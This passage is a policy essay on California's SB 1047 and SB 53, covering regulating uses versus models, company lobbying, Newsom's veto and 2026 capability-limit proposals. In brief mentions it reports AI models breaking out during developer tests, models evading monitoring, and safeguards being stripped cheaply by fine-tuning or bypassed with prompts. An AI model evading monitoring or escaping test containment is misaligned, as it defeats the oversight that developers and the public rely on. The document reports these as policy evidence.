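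## California's SB 1047: regulate uses or models?

Andrew Ng's main objection to SB 1047 was that California should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. That objection would stand even if every harm in the bill were likely. IBM had made the same argument to Congress in 2023, and in the summer of 2024 Ng and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, defended it in much more detail.

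### Motors, blenders and bombs

In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a June 2024 letter in his newsletter, Ng distinguished technologies, which people can apply in many ways, from applications, which serve a particular need. An electric motor is a technology that becomes part of an application when someone puts it in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng argued that if the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful. That might prevent some guided bombs, but also blenders and dialysis machines. A regulator can examine a blender and work out what might go wrong with it.

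Ng's idea that safety is a property of applications came from two Princeton computer scientists. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, used phishing as an example. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click a link, but so might a marketing email. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a developer could only stop its model from writing phishing emails by stopping it from writing emails. Narayanan and Kapoor thought biology was similar, because most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be about ordinary laboratory work.

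Engineers in other fields also start from the context in which a system is used. According to *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025), safety engineers traditionally assess a self-driving car for particular road layouts, speed limits and weather.

Li's article, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (Li, 2024), appeared in Fortune on 6 August. She objected that the bill would hold both the person who misused a model and its original developer liable. She wrote that no developer could "predict every possible use of their model", so developers would "pull back and act defensively". She was most worried about open models, whose developers let anyone download the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The bill required a "kill switch", and she thought programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone else could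 turn off. She also thought universities would suffer, because their students learn by studying open models.

Ng added that safeguards fail, because nobody had found a way to stop people from retraining an open model to remove them, and cleverly written prompts could get past those of closed models. On this view, a developer often cannot recognise a harmful use from the request and cannot reliably prevent one after release, so making the developer liable would do little for safety and would discourage people from sharing their work.

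### The replies to Li

Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Altman in 2023, answered Li in an open letter. He pointed out that the bill required developers only to take reasonable safeguards against a few severe harms, not to predict every use. He also complained that Li, who said she favoured AI legislation, had made no concrete suggestion for dealing with those harms.

Bengio's reply appeared in Fortune on 15 August. In *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024), he stressed that developers would assess the risks themselves and that the bill covered only the most expensive models. He disagreed with Li most sharply about open release. People were using one open model to produce child sexual abuse images on a massive scale, against its developer's terms of use, and "we can never go back". (Neither he nor Ng was a detached observer. Wiener's office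 had helped arrange Bengio's article, while Ng ran an AI investment fund and sat on Amazon's board.)

Marcus's point considerably weakens the argument that developers cannot foresee how their models will be used. A developer who cannot foresee every use of a model can still test whether it will plan an attack on a power station. Ng's point about safeguards can also support regulating models, because if nobody can make a model safe after release, the decision to release it matters more.

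Narayanan and Kapoor allowed some exceptions. They thought developers should train models to refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They also wanted outside testers to give early warning of models that could automate a complex cyberattack, although they expected the defences to be mostly outside the model. Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safeguards work best in the model and others where people deploy it, so blanket rules against either are unhelpful.

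The motor is a poor comparison for a very capable model, which might supply the plan for an attack, write the software and carry it out. Someone who uses a motor in a bomb still has to supply the explosive, the guidance system and the plan. Bengio and Marcus also chose poor comparisons when they asked why AI should escape the kind of rules that apply to medicines and aircraft. Those are finished products with a known purpose, so Ng could call them applications.

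A closer comparison is ammonium nitrate, which is both a fertiliser and an ingredient in bombs. Many countries restrict who can buy it before any misuse occurs. These restrictions are an exception to the principle in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025), published by Andreessen Horowitz, that governments have long regulated technology "based on how it's used, not how it's made".

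### Which version of the bill?

Some of the disagreement arose because the bill kept changing. Two days before the veto, Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) listed four common errors about the bill, concerning the certainty it required, perjury, the kill switch and the size of the companies it covered. Legislators had amended the bill partly in response to these errors.

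SB 1047 never required developers to guarantee safety, despite claims that it did. It originally required "reasonable assurance", which the August amendments replaced with "reasonable care". Brookings thought the new standard was probably less rigorous but legally clearer, since courts have applied reasonable care for centuries.

Ng's objections to the summer text were better founded. In a second letter, published in *AI's Cloudy Path to Zero Emissions, Amazon's Agent Builders, Claude's UI Advance*, he warned that developers would have to certify, under penalty of perjury, how much harm their models might do, which he said leading researchers did not know. He also feared that the new Frontier Model Division would extend the rules to small teams that fine-tune a large model (train it further for their own purposes). Brookings counted the claim that the bill covered small companies as an error,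 but the June text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, and the division could have lowered the computing threshold. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* reports that the August amendments abolished the division, removed the perjury penalty, and exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning.

Li's complaint about the kill switch also had some basis when she made it. A 20 June amendment had limited the shutdown duty to copies "controlled by a developer", but the same definition also mentioned "a covered model" without that limit. The final text added the limit there too. In September, Mark Lemley, a law professor interviewed in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, still argued that developers of open models could not ensure that an "off switch" worked on copies other people had changed, although by then the bill did not require them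 to.

The August amendments also narrowed the liability that Ng had compared to suing the motor manufacturer, making a developer responsible only for harm that its model had caused or "materially enabled". *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the amended bill, explains that judges would often ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway. A manufacturer of ordinary motors would be unlikely to be liable under that test, because a bomb maker can buy a similar motor elsewhere.

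Some objections still applied to the bill's final text. The word "reasonable" remained vague, and Ng had asked what would happen if a jury judged a developer's precautions years later, after opinion about AI had changed. The bill listed factors for a court to consider, including how a developer's safety plan compared with its rivals' plans, but none was conclusive. Lemley thought it was overkill to apply the rules to an AI that writes poetry, and the bill did cover large models regardless of how customers used them.

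The remaining objection concerned changes that other people make to a model. In June, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had noted that the original developer would stay responsible until someone else had added nearly a third of the original computing. They doubted that anyone could add that much. According to OpenAI, a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which the staff put at about 200,000 tokens, or fragments of text. Leaked figures suggested that GPT-4's original training had used 13 trillion tokens. The final text kept the computing threshold, though the "materially enabled" test gave developers some protection.

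### An attack on a power grid

Suppose someone uses a frontier model to break into a Californian electricity company's control systems and cuts power to several cities for a week, causing $2 billion in damage.

A law on uses would apply to someone who used AI to hack a power company, but that hacking is already a crime. The law could also cover organisations that use AI in sensitive areas. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted on Willison's blog (2024), wanted to regulate uses in "healthcare, criminal justice, and critical infrastructure". That would help if the power company ran its grid with AI and the AI failed. But in the hacking example, the company may not use AI at all, and the attacker does not intend to comply.

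A duty on the electricity company to secure its network would be more useful. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended putting defences where attacks happen, which works whatever tool the attacker uses. This is probably the best answer opponents of model rules have, although it regulates power companies rather than uses of AI. It also leaves each company to keep up with whatever the next model can do.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have bound a model's developer long before any attack, by requiring it to secure the model, test it and add safeguards before release. The developer would also have had to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. An attack would have counted as a critical harm only if the model had carried it out or given "precise instructions", and not if an ordinary person could reasonably have found the information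 elsewhere.

The August amendments ruled out fines until a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat, though a court could order a developer to stop doing something dangerous. If the computing used to train a model cost $100 million, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $10 million. That is far less than $2 billion, but the state could also sue for damages.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *California’s Push to Regulate AI Goes Too Far* objected to this kind of liability by citing a 2000 attack in which a 15-year-old known as MafiaBoy used a personal computer to knock Yahoo, eBay and Amazon offline. It argued that prosecuting Microsoft for the attack would have been "ludicrous". That is right, but Microsoft's software did not plan the attack or give him instructions for it. The case is better evidence that the bill's $500 million threshold would be hard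 to apply, since estimates of the damage ranged from $7.5 million to $1.2 billion.

If the attacker is abroad, Californian prosecutors may never reach them. A law on models has a clear advantage here, because the developer's duties would be the same wherever the user was. That advantage disappears if Californian courts can't reach the developer either. An attacker could choose such a developer's model, and then only the electricity company's defences would help.

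Public weights cause trouble both for laws that regulate uses and for laws that regulate models. An attacker can strip out a model's safeguards and run a private copy. Brookings said people could remove the safeguards from the open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested requiring anyone who hosts a model to monitor it for misuse, but here the host is the attacker. SB 1047's shutdown duty would not have covered the attacker's copy either.

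The bill could only have worked before a model's weights were published, when the developer had to test how dangerous the model might become after others modified it. A developer who found a serious risk could not have relied on safeguards that anyone could remove, and might have had to keep the weights private. Li's fear for open models was therefore justified for the most dangerous ones, even after the kill switch was no longer a problem. Bengio accepted that the rules would be demanding for much more advanced open models. He thought a democratic process should weigh the risks and benefits of releasing them, because otherwise the most reckless company would decide.

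With a closed model, the developer may be the first to notice an attack. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that misuse is much easier to recognise from hundreds of requests by one account than from a single request. They also mentioned the "least cost avoider" principle, under which the law puts a duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. In an attack on the electricity grid, that could be the developer, the electricity company or both.

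The model might also never leave the company that built it. If it attacked the grid while writing software for its developer, a law on high-risk uses might not apply, because writing software is not normally a high-risk use. SB 1047 would have covered this case, because it required the assessment and safeguards before any use beyond training, "reasonable evaluation" and legal compliance. It would have covered break-ins during tests, like those that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026, less fully. Developers would still have had to secure the model and be able to shut it down before training began, and they would have had to report within 72 hours any incident that increased the risk of a critical harm.

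### A hiring tool that discriminates

A law on uses works much better when a company buys a tool built on the same model to rank job applicants. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the tool selects 300 men and 180 women for interviews. The women's selection rate is 60% of the men's. Under a long-standing American rule of thumb, anything below 80% is evidence of discrimination. A regulator can calculate this ratio without knowing anything about the model.

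The regulator would learn much less from testing the model by itself, because the result depends on the job, the applicants, the instructions the employer gave the tool and whether a person checks its rankings. SB 1047 did not cover this harm, as Li complained. Ng wanted laws that would cover it. *Andrew Ng Statement*, submitted to a Senate forum, called for software that does not discriminate when deciding who gets insurance or credit. His *Keep Open Source Free* praised the EU for regulating tools that sort job applications, but criticised its reporting requirements for developers of foundation models.

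The problems that weaken a law on uses in the grid attack matter little for a biased hiring tool. The employer recruits locally, so a court can reach it, and its duty is the same even if it downloaded the model or only uses the tool internally. It has a reputation to protect and probably wants to obey the law. The harm happens one applicant at a time, so a regulator who finds it after a month can prevent most of it. However, the employer may be unable to correct a bias that came from the model's training data, as Gebru and colleagues argued in Brussels, and might have to stop using the tool.

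### Newsom's reasons

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he complained that the bill ignored whether a system "is deployed in high-risk environments", makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. He said it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

This was close to Ng's argument. It is a good reason to regulate a hiring tool where an employer uses it, but a weak reason to exempt the developer from a law against attacks on the grid. An attacker's laptop is not a high-risk environment, and a model that writes poems for one person may write malware for another. The bill also did not require a new assessment for each use, such as writing a poem.

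Newsom also objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. This objection has little to do with deployment, and it supports covering more models or choosing them by capability. Li had called the bill's threshold arbitrary because it might one day cover universities' models, so no single change to it would have satisfied both critics. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, later proposed regulating large developers as companies, instead of particular models or uses. That could cover a large company's small but dangerous model, but not a small company's.

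Newsom agreed with Wiener, the bill's author, that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He called for safety protocols and "proactive guardrails", and disagreed with people who thought there was "no problem here to solve". He listed threats to critical infrastructure among the "current, rapidly evolving risks" that other bills addressed, and said state agencies were already analysing how AI might endanger such infrastructure in California.

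Governor Gavin Newsom wanted any new law to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, but he didn't explain what that would involve. He promised to work with the legislature on a different approach, and he set up a working group of experts to advise on it.

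## AI companies that acknowledged the risk and opposed binding rules

OpenAI, Google and Meta all wrote to California's lawmakers against SB 1047. OpenAI and Google could not easily call catastrophic AI risk speculative, because the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk that the bill's supporters kept citing. The two companies argued instead about who should write the rules and how the rules would affect the industry. Anthropic, whose chief executive had also signed the statement, asked for changes to the bill and then came close to supporting it.

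### OpenAI and licensing

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Altman said in his opening statement on 16 May 2023 that government intervention "will be critical", and suggested that the United States might license and test models "above a threshold of capabilities". The licence would cover developing a model as well as releasing it. "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," he said later. He named the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes, as a precedent for global rules, and thought America's power over the supply of advanced chips might bring other countries in.

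Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming to "plead with us to regulate them". Gary Marcus, who testified alongside Altman, said the big companies' preferred plan "boils down to 'Trust us'". He warned that "missions drift", and said OpenAI had been founded to work without needing a financial return but was now largely beholden to Microsoft.

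When senators pressed him, Altman gave examples of abilities that might require a licence, such as helping to create new biological agents, but did not define the threshold precisely. Asked about liability, he said he did not yet know the right answer. In an essay that same month, he, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, all founders of OpenAI, wanted strict oversight reserved for systems more powerful than any technology yet created. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* quotes their warning against "applying similar standards to technology far below this bar".

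In June 2023, TIME reported that OpenAI had told European officials in 2022 that the AI Act should not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk. A company can consistently support licensing for a future superintelligence and oppose special duties for GPT-3, which nobody considered a catastrophic risk. But such a company is opposing regulation of its current products while requesting it for products it does not yet sell. Whether it sincerely wants those future rules will become clear only when someone drafts a law for the next generation of models.

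California's 2024 bill, SB 1047, set its thresholds above every existing system. OpenAI therefore could not object that they were too low, but it opposed the bill anyway. In May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate and opposed requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model. Two years earlier he had suggested licensing, which is a form of approval, so he now opposed much of his own proposal. He could still reconcile the two positions by saying that no model had reached his threshold, but this would be hard to check because he had given examples of dangerous abilities without a precise definition.

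### The letter against SB 1047

OpenAI sent its letter on 21 August 2024, six days after Wiener's main amendments. *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) reports that the company argued that Congress should regulate AI to avoid a confusing patchwork of state laws, and that companies would leave California if the bill passed.

Wiener called the second point a "tired argument". The bill applied to any company offering its services to Californians, wherever it was based, so a developer that moved to Texas would still have to comply unless it stopped serving Californians. At an event held by Y Combinator, he had said that opponents of California's 2018 privacy law also predicted that everyone would leave, and "That did not happen" (quoted in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*). One privacy law is a weak precedent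 for a law on training AI models, but OpenAI's prediction had no stronger precedent to support it.

The objection to a patchwork of laws is more serious. Marcus put it well at the 2023 hearing, when he described a company having to train a separate model for every country, and perhaps for Missouri and California too, using huge amounts of money and energy. That would be a real danger if states made conflicting rules about what a model may say or what data it may learn from. But SB 1047 required tests, security and a safety plan. A developer could do most of that work once and show the results to any state that asked, though different audits and reporting forms would still add some expense. Marcus later defended SB 1047.

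Two former employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, answered the letter within days. They wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but now opposed an actual bill. They added that Congress had shown no willingness to act and could override California's law if it ever did. This is a good reply to the argument for federal rules, because the state law could serve until Congress had something better to replace it with. Wiener did not expect Congress to pass anything substantial soon either. Republicans promised in their platform that summer to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, and Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing framework still had no published text in September.

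According to The Markup, Kokotajlo had already told reporters that he supported SB 1047 because he had witnessed a breach of safety procedures in 2022, when Microsoft gave a few thousand people in India early access to an OpenAI model without approval. He believed the bill would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. That is doubtful for this model, since the bill's computing threshold excluded every model in existence even two years later. His broader point was that a company under pressure cannot be relied on to follow its own procedures, and an outsider would normally learn of such a lapse only from someone inside.

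Vox reported in 2024 that OpenAI required departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company or risk losing stock options worth up to millions of dollars. OpenAI later dropped the terms. SB 1047 would have protected employees who reported a dangerous model to the state. Google, Meta and Microsoft said little about that part of the bill in their long letters.

### Google and Meta

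Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, wrote to Wiener in June that the bill would deter innovation in the state and discourage companies from releasing open models. Meta had the most to lose on open models, since people had downloaded its Llama models more than 300 million times.

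Meta is a weaker example than the others of a company that acknowledged catastrophic risk. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had signed the 2023 letter from European executives, which said that very little was known about the real risks. But Meta, like Google and OpenAI, had promised the Biden administration that it would manage the risks of its models. Major developers had also signed commitments on testing and safety at international meetings in Britain and South Korea.

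A company that has made these promises to test its models for severe dangers cannot easily argue that the tests are a waste of money, and if it already runs them, a law requiring them adds less to its costs. SB 1047 would have added a penalty for stopping. According to The Markup, Wiener wanted one because the companies might soon have different leaders facing unpredictable pressures for profit. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, thought the companies feared the liability itself, which was "alien to tech".

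A less cynical explanation is that an engineer who believes in testing might still prefer a voluntary promise, which lets a company change its tests as it learns, to a statute that lets a jury decide years later whether the tests were reasonable. This explanation fits Google better than Meta, which in 2025 also refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice.

### Anthropic's conditions

Anthropic offered in July 2024 to support SB 1047 if the legislature amended it. Among other changes, it asked legislators to drop the planned Frontier Model Division and to stop the attorney general from suing developers for negligence when no disaster had happened. The August amendments largely met both demands.

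Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its possible harms to the industry. He expected the bill to lead companies to be more open about safety and to spend more on reducing risk. He still worried about overly broad enforcement and reporting, and did not ask Newsom to sign. According to Brice, Amodei called it "critical" to have "some framework for managing frontier AI systems", whether or not it was SB 1047.

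Anthropic supported the bill only after asking the legislature to remove the power to sue before a catastrophe. That power was the part of the bill most likely to make a careless developer change its ways in time, so a supporter of the original bill could fairly count Anthropic among the companies that weakened it. But Wiener needed to show Newsom that a frontier developer could accept the law, and Anthropic was the only one of these four that said it could.

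In 2025 Anthropic supported California's SB 53, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, opposed a Senate draft that would have stopped states from passing AI laws for ten years. He argued that AI would advance too quickly for a ten-year ban, which would leave it without oversight. He asked instead for a national standard requiring developers to publish their safety practices (CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*).

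In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) explained why Anthropic had asked for so little regulation. In the early years, he wrote, AI looked to most policymakers like "the latest consumer app or cryptocurrency". Nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so even people who wanted rules found it hard to design good ones. Anthropic therefore backed laws that would produce information, so that legislators could aim stricter ones later. Zoe Lofgren had started from much the same uncertainty when she opposed SB 1047, but she concluded that California should wait for the evidence, whereas Amodei wanted the law to make companies produce it.

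By June 2026, Amodei thought it was time to stop waiting. He called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and said that President Trump's executive order on AI should have gone further, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its summary of the plan, Anthropic wrote that Congress should preempt state rules with federal law only if it passes something at least as strong as the company's proposal, and should leave the states free on other matters, such as child safety. Amodei raised compulsion again in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back".

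### Money for elections

In April 2026 OpenAI published a set of policy ideas for superintelligence, which some critics called a cover for "regulatory nihilism", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, who had worked to pass SB 1047, thought the document was a real improvement on its "floaty" predecessors and liked its suggestions on auditing and incident reporting. But he also pointed to Leading the Future, a political action committee that raises money to influence elections and promotes policies friendly to the AI industry. Brockman, OpenAI's president, was the committee's biggest donor, and Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, was reputedly one of the people behind it.

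Brockman's donation is not a decision by OpenAI, and a donor may dislike having fifty different state laws or have reasons unrelated to safety. Still, an observer can learn more from political donations than from a policy document, because donations cost the donor money and go toward particular candidates. OpenAI's stated reason for opposing SB 1047 would be more credible if the committee backed candidates who wanted a strong federal testing law, and less credible if it spent against legislators because they had written safety laws, with no federal bill to replace those laws.

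### The limits proposed in late 2026

OpenAI described the danger in stronger terms as its models improved. In November 2025 it warned of "potentially catastrophic" risks from superintelligence (Outlook Business, *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*). Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, have proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary (The Decoder, *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*). On 6 September 2026 Pachocki wrote that laboratories could not keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". He wanted their voluntary commitments to become mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies (Mink, *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*). In a policy post that autumn, OpenAI described "a closing window to establish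 durable safeguards".

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed evolving limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier laboratory should make the same commitment.

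SB 1047 was less drastic than the limits Altman and Brockman proposed. It required developers to test their models and withhold dangerous ones, but it did not cap how capable a safe model could be. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories kept to it, or what would happen to one that did not. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education technologist Downes (2026) called their proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

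That is too dismissive, because OpenAI did name something to measure. Pachocki had suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Suppose a model reads N words and gives the word that actually comes next a probability of p₁ the first time, p₂ the second time, and so on. Its loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and its perplexity is e^L. (In practice models predict fragments of words.) A model that gives the right word a probability of one in ten every time has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing blindly among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower scores. Laboratories measure this after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

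Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published his company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed with the aim and wrote that developers must avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight, but he thought loss alone would make a poor limit. Loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise solving problems and writing code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

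A developer could also cheat on a perplexity limit. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would be bad at predicting text containing that letter, so its perplexity would make it look less capable than it was. They still thought a perplexity limit would be good, though less good than other proposals for slowing down. They considered it harder to game than a developer's promise to write a convincing safety argument, because it rests on a concrete measurement.

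Kaplan also worried that a cap on pretraining would push companies into more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic had evidence that faulty reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. He suggested tracking loss alongside a model's overall ability after training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

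Kaplan and Pachocki disagree about a gauge, but both accept that there is something to measure. Their exchange is awkward for anyone who opposed SB 1047 because nobody could estimate the danger, although perplexity measures capability, not the probability of a catastrophe. Both companies, however, were discussing voluntary commitments. OpenAI said that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", and that shared rules were necessary so that cautious laboratories would not fall behind. If caution puts a company at such a disadvantage, a company that quietly ignores a voluntary limit gains an advantage over every company that keeps it. Altman and Brockman left out this problem, which is the usual reason for making a rule compulsory.

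### Why oppose the rules?

OpenAI's stated reason, that the rules should be federal, explains its August 2024 letter well enough, but not Altman's May 2025 remarks to Congress, which were about federal policy. The contradiction is only partial, because SB 1047 did not require a licence and Altman might sincerely have wanted a federal testing law without one. The best evidence of this would be OpenAI lobbying for a federal bill with duties like SB 1047's. A company's position on state laws in the meantime is also evidence. Anthropic prefers federal law too, but it would keep the state laws until Congress passes something as strong.

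Cost is a weaker explanation than it seems. Anthropic was a smaller company and would have faced the same tests and audits, so cost should have concerned it at least as much. The August amendments reduced the burden on both companies, yet within days they had taken different sides. However, OpenAI had many more users, any of whom might do something that led to a lawsuit, so its expected liability may have been larger. Internal estimates of compliance costs would help settle this if a court or legislature obtained them.

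Competition explains the companies' positions in 2026 better than their positions in 2024. Altman and Brockman now openly say they want rivals bound by the same limits, but SB 1047 would already have bound every American rival that sold a large enough model in California. It would have done less about foreign developers. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the data company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, open models from abroad, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. A company worried mainly about foreign rivals should become more willing to accept binding rules once an international agreement covers those rivals.

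Both companies have been suspected of seeking regulatory capture, and Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic's advocacy attracts this suspicion. The simple version, that a company warned of catastrophe in order to burden small competitors, fits SB 1047 badly. The bill bound only developers spending more than $100 million on a model, so a company with that motive should have welcomed it, or at least not fought it. The founders of OpenAI wanted lesser systems exempted, and Amodei has repeatedly asked for lighter rules for small companies, according to Lawfare. Because marketing works whether or not a law follows, OpenAI's opposition better supports Brooke Gladstone's suspicion that the 2023 warnings were good marketing.

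A subtler version of the capture argument is harder to dismiss. The businesses most likely to threaten OpenAI or Anthropic are well-funded challengers just behind them, rather than tiny companies, and a rule aimed at the frontier would apply to those challengers first, when they reach it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace, and he asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. But a common ceiling would also constrain the leader, which would reach it first and then have to wait while the others caught up. One way to distinguish capture from concern is to look at who sets the ceiling and whether the leaders accept an independent body that can hold them back while a rival catches up.

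People within a company also disagree. Saunders and Kokotajlo left OpenAI over such disagreements, and Pachocki's September call for mandatory standards was firmer about enforcement than Altman and Brockman's November post. A company's scientist may sincerely warn of the risk while its lobbyist sincerely writes a letter opposing binding rules. But disagreement between colleagues cannot explain why Brockman signed the proposal for limits and was also the biggest donor to a committee that promotes the industry's preferred policies. He may believe that the committee will help elect people who would write those limits into law. That would be easier to believe if he and Altman published a bill they would support, with a number for the first limit and the name of the agency that would enforce it.

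## California's SB 53

In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked three academics to advise California on rules for frontier AI. They were Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford HAI, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had opposed SB 1047 and seemed unlikely to argue for acting on harms that nobody had yet seen. In Stanford HAI's interview *AI Pioneer Fei-Fei Li*, she said she was "more concerned about the risks that are here and now". In early 2025 she said that AI policy must rest on "science, not science fiction", according to Kowatek's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li says AI policy must be based on ‘science’*. Weeks later, her group published a draft arguing that lawmakers could have good evidence of a danger before it hurt anyone. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second bill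 on frontier AI.

### Evidence without an accident

The group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on 17 June 2025. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that evidence includes theory, simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other technologies, as well as recorded harm. Their example is a nuclear weapon, which people can know to be enormously destructive without watching one go off.

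That is a good answer to anyone who thinks a harm is speculative simply because it has never happened. But physicists could predict a nuclear explosion because they had a well-tested theory of fission, and nobody has a comparable theory of what the next AI model will do. Bommasani and colleagues admitted that the science of testing AI is immature, and noted that some experts think large-scale harm is decades away while others think it could come within months. They therefore recommended rules that would produce more evidence, such as public disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, but did not endorse any bill.

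Their historical comparisons were meant to show the harm delay can do. In 1988 a graduate student released a worm that compromised 5–10% of machines on the internet within a day. Researchers had warned about weak security long before, but by the time the internet became commercial, its insecure design was hard to change. Tobacco companies paid for public statements stressing uncertainty about smoking while their own research confirmed the harm, and weak federal rules displaced stronger state measures.

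The closest parallel to the dispute over AI is in the energy industry, where a company called forecasts speculative while holding good evidence for them. In 1968 a report for the American Petroleum Institute predicted that carbon dioxide levels could rise by a quarter by 2000, and warned of melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's researchers later made their own projections of global warming, 63–83% of which proved accurate, while the company publicly treated such projections as uncertain or speculative.

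All these warnings turned out to be right, and the group deliberately chose moments when regulation could have made a difference. Such cases cannot show how often alarming forecasts about a new technology come true, because they leave out the false alarms. Some commenters on the draft also objected that AI companies are much more open than tobacco companies were, since they publish safety plans and test results. Bommasani and colleagues replied that they did not mean to suggest the two industries had the same motives. The comparisons do support the narrower point that a company often learns about a danger before anyone else does, which makes a duty to disclose useful even if the danger proves small.

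The group also used seat belts to argue that safety rules need not ruin an industry. American carmakers opposed the seat belt requirement that took effect in 1968, but belts did not make cars unaffordable. This comparison is weaker because seat belts are a proven way to prevent common injuries, and AI developers have no equally reliable way to prevent the harms these bills address.

### What changed between March and June

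The March draft called the evidence on cyberattacks and biological weapons "inconclusive", according to SiliconANGLE's *Report co-authored by Fei-Fei Li stresses need for AI regulations* (2025). By June, Bommasani and colleagues thought there was more evidence, even since the March draft, that models could help novices with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more evidence about loss of control. They relied largely on developers' own test results, including OpenAI's statement that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. But they kept the word "inconclusive" in their general assessment of these risks.

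The group also changed how it described people who warn of the most extreme risks. The draft had warned that inaction would have extremely serious consequences "if those who speculate about the most extreme risks are right". The final version called them "those whose analysis points to the most extreme risks", though the group was still uncertain whether they were right.

People on both sides of the debate over SB 1047 praised the draft, including Wiener. Dean Ball, who had welcomed the bill's veto, called the draft a "promising step".

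### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to a staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk, what safeguards they apply, how they protect unreleased models from theft, and how they manage the risks of models they use only internally. The law does not set a standard for the framework, so a company with a weak plan can comply by publishing it and following it.

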